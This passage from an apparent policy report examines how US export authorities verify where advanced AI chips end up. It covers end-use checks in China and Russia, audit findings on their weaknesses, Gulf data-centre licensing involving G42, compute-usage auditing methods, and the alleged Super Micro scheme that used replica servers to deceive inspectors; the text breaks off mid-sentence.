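By 2022 even the ordinary visits had stopped. Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, later testified that China had not allowed a single check in more than two years. On 7 October 2022, the same day that it issued its first broad controls on AI chips, BIS adopted a policy for this situation. The trade newsletter WTTL (2022) summarized its two stages:

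- If the host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS adds the company to the Unverified List.
- If the government still does not cooperate, BIS begins a second 60-day process to move the company to the Entity List.

Exporters cannot use licence exceptions, which let them ship some controlled goods without applying for a licence, to supply parties on the Unverified List. The Entity List is much harsher, because it generally requires a licence for everything subject to American export rules, and BIS often refuses. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second clock started immediately, so BIS could begin moving them to the Entity List in early December, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. BIS added 31 parties to the Unverified List that day and removed nine, all of them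 in China. The additions included YMTC, a large Chinese maker of memory chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List, Sets New 60-Day Clock* (2022).

The policy punishes a company for something its government does. The law firm Paul Hastings objected that BIS could now put a foreign company on the Entity List because of official conduct unrelated to the company, and that the company would struggle to challenge the decision. The policy is meant to put pressure on the government through the company. BIS has no leverage over a Chinese ministry, but a Chinese manufacturer about to lose its American suppliers has a strong reason to ask the ministry to let the inspectors in.

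China did let inspectors in, and BIS completed more than 130 checks there in the year after the announcement, according to Kurland's written testimony, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). After successful checks, BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List in December 2022 and another 27 in August 2023. BIS moved YMTC from the Unverified List to the Entity List in December 2022, but the reason it gave was a risk that YMTC would pass American goods to Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese companies already on the Entity List.

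The first 25 removals came before China reopened its borders, which suggests that the threat was a major reason checks resumed. Some visits might have resumed without it, however, because China had severe pandemic travel restrictions during the two years without checks and dropped most of those restrictions around the turn of 2023.

Russia still did not allow the visits. By Kurland's account, BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. A Chinese company could keep its American suppliers if a visit went well. But BIS had refused most sensitive exports to Russia since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so Russian companies had little left to lose, and their government had even less reason to admit American officials.

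It is less clear whether the pressure gave BIS better access in China as well as more visits. In December 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a review of BIS and accused it of allowing a virtually unrestricted flow of technology to companies under Communist Party control, according to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). McCaul is a critic of BIS, but his review gives specific terms for the checks. It said they still needed Chinese approval and had to take place within 180 days. It also said the agreement allowed only one full-time export control officer in the country, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. McCaul wanted Commerce to renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports to China further.

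American officials, too, were evidently unhappy with the visits they were getting. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that they were "clear about how we expect end-use checks to happen" at the first meeting of a new US-Chinese group on export enforcement in August 2023.

The policy restored the visits but, as far as is publicly known, did not change their terms. Kurland gave a total of 130 checks but did not say how many were favourable, what the officials saw or how many visits came before shipment. A host that knows the date of a visit can also prepare for it, and in the Super Micro case the preparations allegedly included replica servers.

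### Checking Russia from other countries

BIS posted an officer to Moscow in fiscal year 2004 but had none in Russia twenty years later. Companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Armenia and elsewhere were buying American chips and sending them on to Russia, a practice called transshipment. BIS could still visit these companies if their governments allowed it.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), issued on 4 May, examined how well this worked in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS's case system contained 2,988 end-use checks worldwide for those years, and BIS had recorded 676 of them as mainly concerning Russia or Belarus. The auditors read the files of 157 of the 676, including all 38 rated unfavourable, all 94 rated unverified and 25 that they selected by judgement from those rated favourable. They also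 interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen whom to visit, and the specialists' supervisors.

An unfavourable rating means the official saw signs of a violation. An unverified rating means the official could not complete the check, for example because the company had vanished or would not cooperate.

| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 143 | 401 | 544 |
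| Unfavourable | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| All checks | 174 | 502 | 676 |

The audit gives no breakdown by country. Because BIS was refusing to license high-risk goods for Russia and Belarus, the specialists concentrated on shipments that might reach those countries through others. The number of checks nearly tripled in the second year, and unfavourable results rose from two to 36.

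Almost 20% of the checks were not favourable, which BIS argued demonstrated their effectiveness. Most of those were checks that officials could not complete. Officials found signs of a violation in 38 cases, or 5.6%. Neither percentage measures how much American technology was reaching Russia, because the specialists chose shipments that appeared risky.

The specialists also chose shipments in different ways. One looked for transactions from the past year, another went back five years, and most did not know of or use the document that set out BIS's priorities. None had carried out a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and did not write down why they chose each shipment.

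The auditors also criticized BIS for checking less than 1% of exported items each year. BIS replied, fairly, that this percentage is a poor measure of the danger because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or harmless, such as farm products. The percentage of suspicious chip shipments that BIS visited would be more useful, but BIS's systems could not produce it.

### After a failed check

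When BIS cannot inspect a final user in Russia, a failed check on an intermediary elsewhere mainly makes it harder for that intermediary to buy again. Specialists are supposed to put every company with a failed check on an internal watch list, which triggers a closer look at future licence applications. For an unfavourable check, they must also open an investigative lead. They did not always take these steps.

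Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had produced no investigative lead. Specialists had promptly added entries to the watch list for only 26 of the 94 unverified checks. They had made no entry in 15 cases, and made 19 entries only after the auditors asked. The longest delay was 706 days, during which a company that BIS had failed to verify could apply for another licence without this entry on the watch list.

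The public Unverified List did not help much either. None of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 in fiscal 2023 did. Listing was not compulsory, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated the companies in 19 of the cases. One supposed buyer in Hong Kong had not answered the request for a check and had no premises there. The visiting officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

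Under the October 2022 policy, BIS threatened to put Chinese companies on the Entity List when Beijing blocked a visit, yet it often did not list a suspicious intermediary that it had tried to visit and could not find. In the Hong Kong case, the visit succeeded and the failure came in the paperwork afterwards.

In 111 of the 157 cases, the case system lacked shipping papers or other evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the visiting officer's report. Supervisors had therefore approved final ratings without seeing the supporting photographs or invoices, and some "favourable" ratings may have rested on little more than a colleague's summary.

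The auditors had also planned to assess how BIS prosecuted violators, but dropped this because BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it opened on Russia and Belarus in those two years. An investigation usually takes four or five years.

BIS also had tools other than visits. It said it had put more than 815 parties in Russia, Belarus and other countries on the Entity List, and had worked with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom on a list of 50 items that Russia especially wanted for its weapons. The auditors did not test these claims. Research by the KSE Institute in Kyiv, cited in the subcommittee's report, found that Russian imports of battlefield goods had largely returned to their pre-war level by the end of 2023.

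### Eleven officers for the world

In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers posted to Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Taiwan, Turkey, Singapore, Hong Kong, China and India. It also had one analyst in Canada. BIS made 2,988 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year. Twenty years earlier Juster had reported about 600 in a year, with five officers in post by the end of October 2004. BIS's workload has grown too. Licence applications rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

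BIS's annual budget was $191 million at the time of the subcommittee's report, and funding for its core work had hardly grown since 2010 after adjusting for inflation. Congress has since added funds for more export control officers, as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General noted in May 2026.

Countries outside an officer's region depend on the travelling teams, known as Sentinel teams. These have no dedicated budget, so BIS pays for them out of whatever it can spare, and a country may be visited only every two or three years. The subcommittee found that this left gaps where the risk was greatest. Four American chip companies (Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices) together exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia, another suspected route to Russia.

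BIS told the subcommittee that it had made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion over the same two years, almost twice the number in the audit. The two counts probably use different definitions. The auditors included only checks that BIS's system recorded as "primarily" about Russia or Belarus, while BIS's figure may include checks for which Russia was one of several concerns.

More money would solve only part of the problem. BIS's computer systems date from 2006, and officials estimated that modernizing them would cost $100 million. A former official told McCaul's staff that BIS had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there. But more funding would not let BIS station a second full-time officer in Beijing as long as China permits only one.

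The inspector general wanted BIS to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that the answer depended on changing priorities and its officers' access, and that a target would encourage hurried visits. The auditors pointed out that BIS already set yearly targets for checks. The number of checks BIS can make may be very different from the number the risk calls for, and without such an assessment Congress cannot compare the two.

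### H200s for China

In January 2026 the Trump administration created a new need for checks in China by loosening its export rules. BIS had previously reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips there with a presumption of denial. The new rule, published in the Federal Register, lets it decide case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes a second, falls within both limits, but the newer B200 does not.

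The rule requires verification before shipment, but mostly of things that can be checked in the United States. An independent laboratory there must test the chips' performance, which guards against a seller shipping more powerful chips than the licence allows. The seller must also show that sales to China will not leave American customers short. For each product, the total computing power it sends to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what it has sold to customers in the United States. BIS can check this against the company's sales records without the Chinese government's help.

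None of this answers the five questions about a chip abroad. For those, the rule relies largely on the buyer, which must screen its own customers. BIS can read a description of the screening before it grants a licence, but only the company's own customer accounts will later show whether the screening is carried out. The buyer's assurance that no military laboratory will use the chips has the same weakness. BIS can research the company's owners and past dealings in advance, but after delivery it has little besides the company's word unless it makes a visit.

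Such a visit would presumably take place under the 2004 understanding, with the ministry's consent and within 180 days. The official could confirm that the servers had arrived, but the published terms do not guarantee access to the customer records that would show who was using them. The Validated End-User program stalled over a similar review of chipmaking equipment in 2008.

BIS does not appear to have announced a visit to any Chinese data centre holding H200s licensed under the rule. Visits may still have taken place, because BIS has usually released only totals for China, if anything, without naming the companies it visited. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (23 June 2026) examined whether BIS carries out post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong, but the public version is redacted.

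## Gulf data centres: access agreed before the chips arrive

American officials have struggled to widen their access to Chinese sites after goods arrive. They have more leverage before delivery, when the buyer still needs a licence and they can make inspection a condition of granting it. They gained that leverage in the Gulf in October 2023, when BIS extended its chip licensing to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other countries in the region (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both planning very large data centres and wanted Nvidia's chips for them.

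BIS reviewed these applications with a presumption of approval unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Still, Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials had slowed licences for large shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks.

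### A programme for trusted data centres

On 2 October 2024 BIS introduced a standard arrangement called the Data Center Validated End-User authorization. Operators that accepted inspections and regular reporting could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The authorization built on a programme BIS had created for Chinese companies in 2007. It was open to data centres in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under an American arms embargo, including China.

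The terms, set out in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), went much further than an ordinary end-use check:

1. The host government gives the United States assurances that the technology will be safe and secure. It has to negotiate these with the Commerce and State Departments.
2. The operator applies. It lists its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids this, and discloses its dealings with companies under American sanctions. It also describes its guards, network and access rules, and how much computing power each intended use requires.
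3. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the application. If they approve it, BIS sends a letter with conditions for that operator, which can include a limit on the computing power it provides to countries of concern.
4. Every six months the operator reports its inventory of chips, when they arrived and who received them, how it is using the computing power and who its customers are.
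5. American officials may visit the site to review the records and check whether the operator is meeting its conditions.

The host government's assurances addressed the problem that had stalled the earlier programme in China, where companies agreed to on-site reviews but their government did not. The half-yearly reports would have made each visit more useful, because an official could compare the operator's inventory and customer list with what was on the site, and ask why a customer in the January report was missing from the July one. The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

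BIS does not appear to have approved any data centre under the programme. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explained that BIS would name each approved operator and its locations in the regulations, so an approval would have been public.

The programme had little time to attract applicants. The AI Diffusion Rule revised it in January 2025 and set baseline security obligations to start a year later, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the programme's guidelines stayed in the regulations. The August 2026 text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still called for applicants to have a credible plan, or a track record, on data-centre security and human rights. The rule of November 2026 removed the programme,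 so nobody knows how well its inspections would have worked.

### American warnings about G42

While BIS was writing these general terms, American officials were negotiating over G42, an AI and cloud-computing group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had used equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies.

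In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the CIA and other American agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. According to the newspaper, officials feared that G42 could pass American technology or Americans' genetic data to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. The CIA had also compiled a classified profile of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon that June.

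These accounts of the intelligence reports came from people who were not free to publish them. The reports are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies had evidence that G42 had diverted technology or only that it had the contacts to do so.

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List. G42 denied his assertions. Peng had already told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 the newspaper reported that G42's investment arm had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

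### Microsoft as investor and supervisor

In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would join its board. The two companies also signed what they described as a binding agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. They published its purpose but not its text.

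Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from the press. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts. In December Axios reported that the United States had licensed chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE on condition that Microsoft kept out people who were from countries under arms embargo or who worked for organizations on the Entity List.

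This arrangement resembles the supervision of exported Crays, in which the vendor's staff worked beside the computer. A cloud company sees its customers' accounts every day, whereas an export control officer might see them for an hour. But Microsoft has reasons not to look closely for breaches, because it owns part of G42, sits on its board and earns money from the same data centres. If it found a breach, it would have to bring a claim against a company in which it had just invested $1.5 billion. American officials are more independent, but no published term gives them direct access to the records.

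The order of events suggests that secret information influenced the deal. Intelligence agencies warned about Huawei and leaks of American technology, a senior official took the warnings to G42's chairman, and G42 then agreed to remove Chinese equipment and restrict access. BIS also said its October 2023 rule addressed concerns that came partly from the intelligence community, though it did not mention G42.

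Some of the terms can be explained without intelligence reports. G42's purchases from Huawei and its Chinese investments were public knowledge, so a negotiator could have asked it to give them up after reading only newspapers. The standard conditions of October 2024, which were not specific to any company, also barred people working for organizations on the Entity List. Intelligence probably mattered more in getting Sullivan to raise G42 with its chairman than in the wording of the conditions. No public document links a clause to an intelligence report, so this is an inference from the dates and the subject matter.

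### The framework of May 2025 and the licences that followed

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and UAE governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI. G42 would build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus there. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, American companies would operate the data centres, and the two governments would regulate access to the computing power, reserving it for large American cloud companies and approved providers. The UAE also promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent diversion.

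The public announcements did not include an inspection schedule or say what form reports would take. The governments also did not publish the number of chips, but Reuters reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of which would go to G42.

The chips arrived more slowly. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. Microsoft said it had done substantial work to meet the security conditions in its licences, but it did not publish those conditions.

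Later that month the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The administration described the terms as "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The law firm also says the administration has in practice applied many of the Diffusion Rule's controls in individual deals.

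An inspector would have to be very precise to check an allowance this small. If each GB300 counts as one GPU, 35,000 of them provide 1.89 billion TPP, and G42 would exceed the November 2026 threshold by renting 223 of them (0.6%) to Chinese companies.

### A list of approved companies

BIS changed the UAE's position again on 10 July 2026, moving it into a more trusted group of countries. BIS cited the UAE's status as a major American defence partner and its commitments to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). But under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), chips may enter without a licence only if the ultimate recipient and every end user are on an approved list or are Emirati government agencies.

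The list contains eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries, as well as G42 and its cloud company, Core42. The approval of government agencies covers the defence ministry and armed forces but not state-owned companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS intends to review licence applications involving it favourably.

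The published conditions are much thinner than those of the 2024 programme:

| | Data-centre programme, 2024 | Approved list for the UAE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews applicants | Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | Commerce, after consulting State and the president's national security adviser |
| Published locations | Each approved site | None for G42 or Core42 |
| Visits by American officials | Operator agrees in advance | No published terms |
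| Inventory reports | Every six months | No published terms |
| Customer lists | With the application and every six months | No published terms |
| Host government | Gives assurances before approval | Has made general commitments to protect technology |

G42 may well have accepted stricter terms privately. The November 2025 authorization came with reporting requirements, and Microsoft's 2024 agreement includes security provisions. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who can request an ordinary end-use check. But without seeing the terms, nobody outside the governments and companies can say whether G42 must show that officer its customer accounts.

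The rule gives BIS a different kind of leverage over the two Emirati companies because their approval expires on 6 April 2027, after 270 days. To stay on the list, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS again, as Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* explains. The rule does not define a US company. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, American authorities could demand records from it under American law, but would still need permission to enter its data centres in the UAE.

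The approval also does not override the controls in part 744 of the regulations, which are based on who uses the chips or for what. In November, BIS added its new control on remote access to that part. G42 can therefore receive chips without a licence as an approved company, but still needs one if the seller knows that G42 will provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold. Holland & Knight list the UAE's own licence requirement among the November changes, though it was already in the July rule.

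Saudi Arabia has no such list. The November rule restored licensing for three groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster, and Saudi Arabia is in one of them, so Humain needs a licence for purchases beyond its existing authorization. This is slower for the Saudis, but each application gives American officials a new chance to ask for records or a visit. An approved company in the UAE, by contrast, can keep buying until BIS withdraws its approval or lets it lapse.

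### Auditing the computing power

An American official with access to G42's accounts would still need a way to interpret them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a "compute provisioning audit", which measures how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. They wrote before the November rule and had in mind a future limit on what foreign providers could sell.

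The provider first collects the logs that show which chips it assigned to which customer, together with the bills. It then calculates each customer's total:

computing done = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the customer's programs achieve. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses them at 40% of their peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The total is

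989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is roughly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. If the provider cannot measure utilization, it can assume a standard value or estimate utilization from how much electricity the chips used. Assuming 40% when actual utilization was 20% would double the result.

The provider then adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed (one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). If the logs show a customer had 1,000 chips but the bill covers 300, either the records are wrong or somebody received computing power that wasn't billed. Avellar and Grunewald want providers to report the totals, with supporting records, to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

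A six-month total does not show whether a customer crossed the November threshold, because that threshold concerns capacity. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for one week would be over the limit, yet it would use only 134,400 chip-hours, about the same as 31 chips running for six months. An auditor therefore needs daily assignment logs as well as the six-month total.

### A site with 10,000 chips

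Avellar and Grunewald compare the customers' computing with the bills. An auditor with a verified inventory can also compare the computing power installed at the site with the computing power sold. The following example is hypothetical.

A data centre has 10,000 H100s at the end of a half-year of 182 days, or 4,368 hours. If all had been there from the first day, they could have supplied 43.68 million chip-hours. The bills cover 33.20 million, as much as 7,600 chips would supply if they ran without a break. The auditor asks what happened to the other 10.48 million and receives these explanations:

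| | Million chip-hours | Equivalent in chips running all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 43.68 | 10,000 |
| Billed to customers | 33.20 | 7,600 |
| Shortfall | 10.48 | 2,400 |
| Of which: 1,000 chips arrived halfway through | 2.18 | 500 |
| Repairs, maintenance and spares | 1.31 | 300 |
| The operator's own work | 1.75 | 400 |
| Capacity that nobody rented | 3.06 | 700 |
| No explanation | 2.18 | 500 |

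All of these explanations can be innocent, and the auditor has to test each one differently. Delivery papers show when the late chips arrived. Repair records should show which servers were out of service and for how long. Broken chips alone would account for very little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre where staff replaced about 0.45% a year, or 45 a year in a fleet of 10,000. But one faulty chip can put an eight-chip server out of use, and planned maintenance can stop a whole row.

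Electricity use is the best check on whether chips that the operator says nobody rented were idle. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts at full load and only around 100 when idle, so the 700 unrented chips would have drawn about 70 kilowatts if idle and 490 if fully used. The site supplies about 12.5 megawatts to its servers, so the difference would be hard to see on the main meter, and the auditor needs readings from individual racks.

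The operator's own work is harder to check than its customers' because it produces no invoices. The operator may be improving its software or developing its own AI model, but a project it describes as its own may also be a joint venture that trains a model for a Chinese partner. The auditor would have to see who gave the instructions and who received the results.

That leaves the 2.18 million chip-hours unexplained. The reason may be innocent, such as free trials for new customers or contracts that charge a flat monthly fee rather than by the hour. Spread over the half-year, the missing hours equal 500 chips, or about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the November threshold. But they could also be 1,000 chips that one customer used for 91 days, which would provide 15.8 million TPP. The gap cannot prove a breach, but the auditor can use it to identify which weeks and racks to ask about.

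An operator could hide a customer by billing its hours to a friendly company in Dubai, and the totals would still agree. The auditor therefore also has to establish who the customers are, by comparing the names on the bills with company registers, bank payments and the accounts that logged in. If a tenant resells its capacity, even the operator may not know who the final user is.

Customers can also spread their work across several providers. Three data centres might each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company and stay well below the threshold. Unless the chips were networked into one pool, the rentals might not break the November rule, and no single audit would reveal all 1,200 chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Competing cloud companies in different countries would need legal permission to do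 this, and they would need to be persuaded.

The paper rates the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated actor could evade it, and acknowledges that the method depends partly on trust because the provider compiles the records. An independent auditor can reduce that dependence by copying the logs directly from the systems that assign chips to customers, but this requires much more access than counting servers.

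### The work behind the bill

Even accurate records would not show what a customer computed, although the pattern of use offers some clues. Training a large model tends to keep many chips busy together for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' daily routines. Neither pattern shows whether the customer is a hospital or a military supplier.

The amount of computing is also a poor guide to danger. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need unusually large amounts of it, so a harmful project could stay below any practical reporting threshold. They propose comparing a customer's declared use with its known business. This might expose a small biology laboratory that rented thousands of chips, but a front company with a plausible business would pass this check.

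To go further, an auditor would need the customer's programs and data, or a technical system that reports on the work without revealing them. G42 has announced an assurance framework for Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Avellar and Grunewald describe the framework as an attempt to make the use of computing power more transparent, and it was still under development when they wrote. Until such a system works and someone other than G42 can check it, American officials who want to know what an Emirati data centre's tenants are computing will have to ask the tenants or find out secretly.

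## Super Micro: replicas prepared for an inspection

An audit of computing power starts from a verified inventory, and US prosecutors allege that three men conspired to fake one. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and was a director and senior vice-president. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the charges and tells readers to treat every fact in them as an allegation.

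That is still the right way to read most of them. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to defraud the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea establishes his guilt on those counts but is not proof against the other two defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

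Sun must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask for it, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027 and the judge is to sentence Sun on 8 September, so more details may emerge.

### The route to China

The Department of Justice describes the route as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
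2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to China, for which nobody had a licence.

The paperwork up to Company-1 showed an American manufacturer selling to a Southeast Asian customer. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records to show that the servers would stay there.

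Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If an eight-GPU server cost $300,000, that would be 1,700 servers, or 13,600 GPUs. If they were all H100s, their computing power would be about 215 million TPP, nearly 18 times the threshold that BIS later set for remote access. The real number may be lower, because the indictment also mentions the newer and more expensive B200.

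### The manufacturer's audit

Super Micro's compliance staff became concerned as Company-1's orders grew. They put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

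EconoTimes reported that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the team was looking at "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, and that the real ones had already gone to China. One auditor allegedly did not look at them in person. According to the indictment, quoted by the Californian television station KION, this auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the replicas.

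The false leases served a purpose because 2,107 servers at ten kilowatts each need about 21 megawatts before cooling, and an electricity supply of that size is much harder to fake than a warehouse of replicas. An auditor who asked the landlord or the power company about the supposed data centre might have discovered the problem without inspecting any hardware.

Prosecutors allege that the compliance team had good reasons to be suspicious and the means to stop the shipments, but failed because people senior to it were helping the smugglers. BIS's rules rely heavily on suppliers to check their customers. Super Micro's own accountants, Ernst & Young, had resigned in October 2024, saying they could no longer rely on management's representations (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). That dispute concerned the company's accounts and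 governance rather than its exports, and a special committee of the board found no evidence of fraud. Super Micro says the conduct alleged in the indictment broke its policies and evaded its controls.

### The Commerce Department's visit

In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to carry out a post-shipment verification of Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for it at a warehouse rented by Company-1, using some of the replicas from the August audit. They unboxed the replicas and used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and reattach them to the boxes and the replicas. They then packed the replicas into Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording of this work to 18 December, the day before the inspection.

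During the visit, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing Company-1 and answered questions in that role. The indictment accuses him of making false statements to the officer about servers supposedly in storage.

The preparations were well suited to an ordinary end-use check, because inspectors would have found the serial numbers on the stickers and Sun would have answered their questions. Servers still in their boxes should prompt suspicion anyway, because a buyer earns nothing from servers it isn't using. But boxed servers don't prove fraud, since some honest buyers wait months for a building or a power connection.

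### What investigators have said about their evidence

The Department of Justice mainly cites surveillance footage and encrypted messages as evidence of the deception. Cameras recorded the work in the warehouse, and prosecutors published stills that they say show Sun and the other broker. In the messages, the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep Super Micro's compliance team and American officials from finding out.

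The department's announcement leaves out how investigators obtained the footage and the messages. The cameras may have belonged to the warehouse's owner, Company-1 or someone else. Encryption protects messages in transit, but anyone who has one of the phones can usually read them, so the messages could have come from a seized device or a participant who cooperated. Investigators could also have used secret surveillance. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, thanked the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which handles requests to other governments for evidence and extradition. A foreign government may therefore have helped to get the footage, or the international office may have been working on Chang's return from Taiwan.

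It is also unclear whether the visit made anyone suspicious. The officer may have noticed something wrong with the servers or the supposed legal assistant, or may have reported nothing unusual, in which case investigators found the footage later. It's also possible that the FBI already suspected Company-1 and that Commerce asked for the visit to see what the company would do. Prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026, three months after the visit. That would be very fast for a $2.5 billion case that began with the visit, so it's more likely that the investigation started earlier. Still, prosecutors can move quickly once they have film of people moving serial numbers.

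The visit may have helped the case even if the officer noticed nothing. It gave Sun and the other broker a reason to handle the replicas in front of a camera and, if the indictment is right, led Sun to lie to a federal official. But that help depended on the cameras. An inspection programme with only the officer's report might have recorded the check on Company-1 as favourable.

### A stricter inspection

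Avellar and Grunewald discuss the case in their paper on verifying chip exports and propose an inspection that would be harder to fool. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS or an accredited private auditor carry it out, though no accreditation system exists yet. It works like this:

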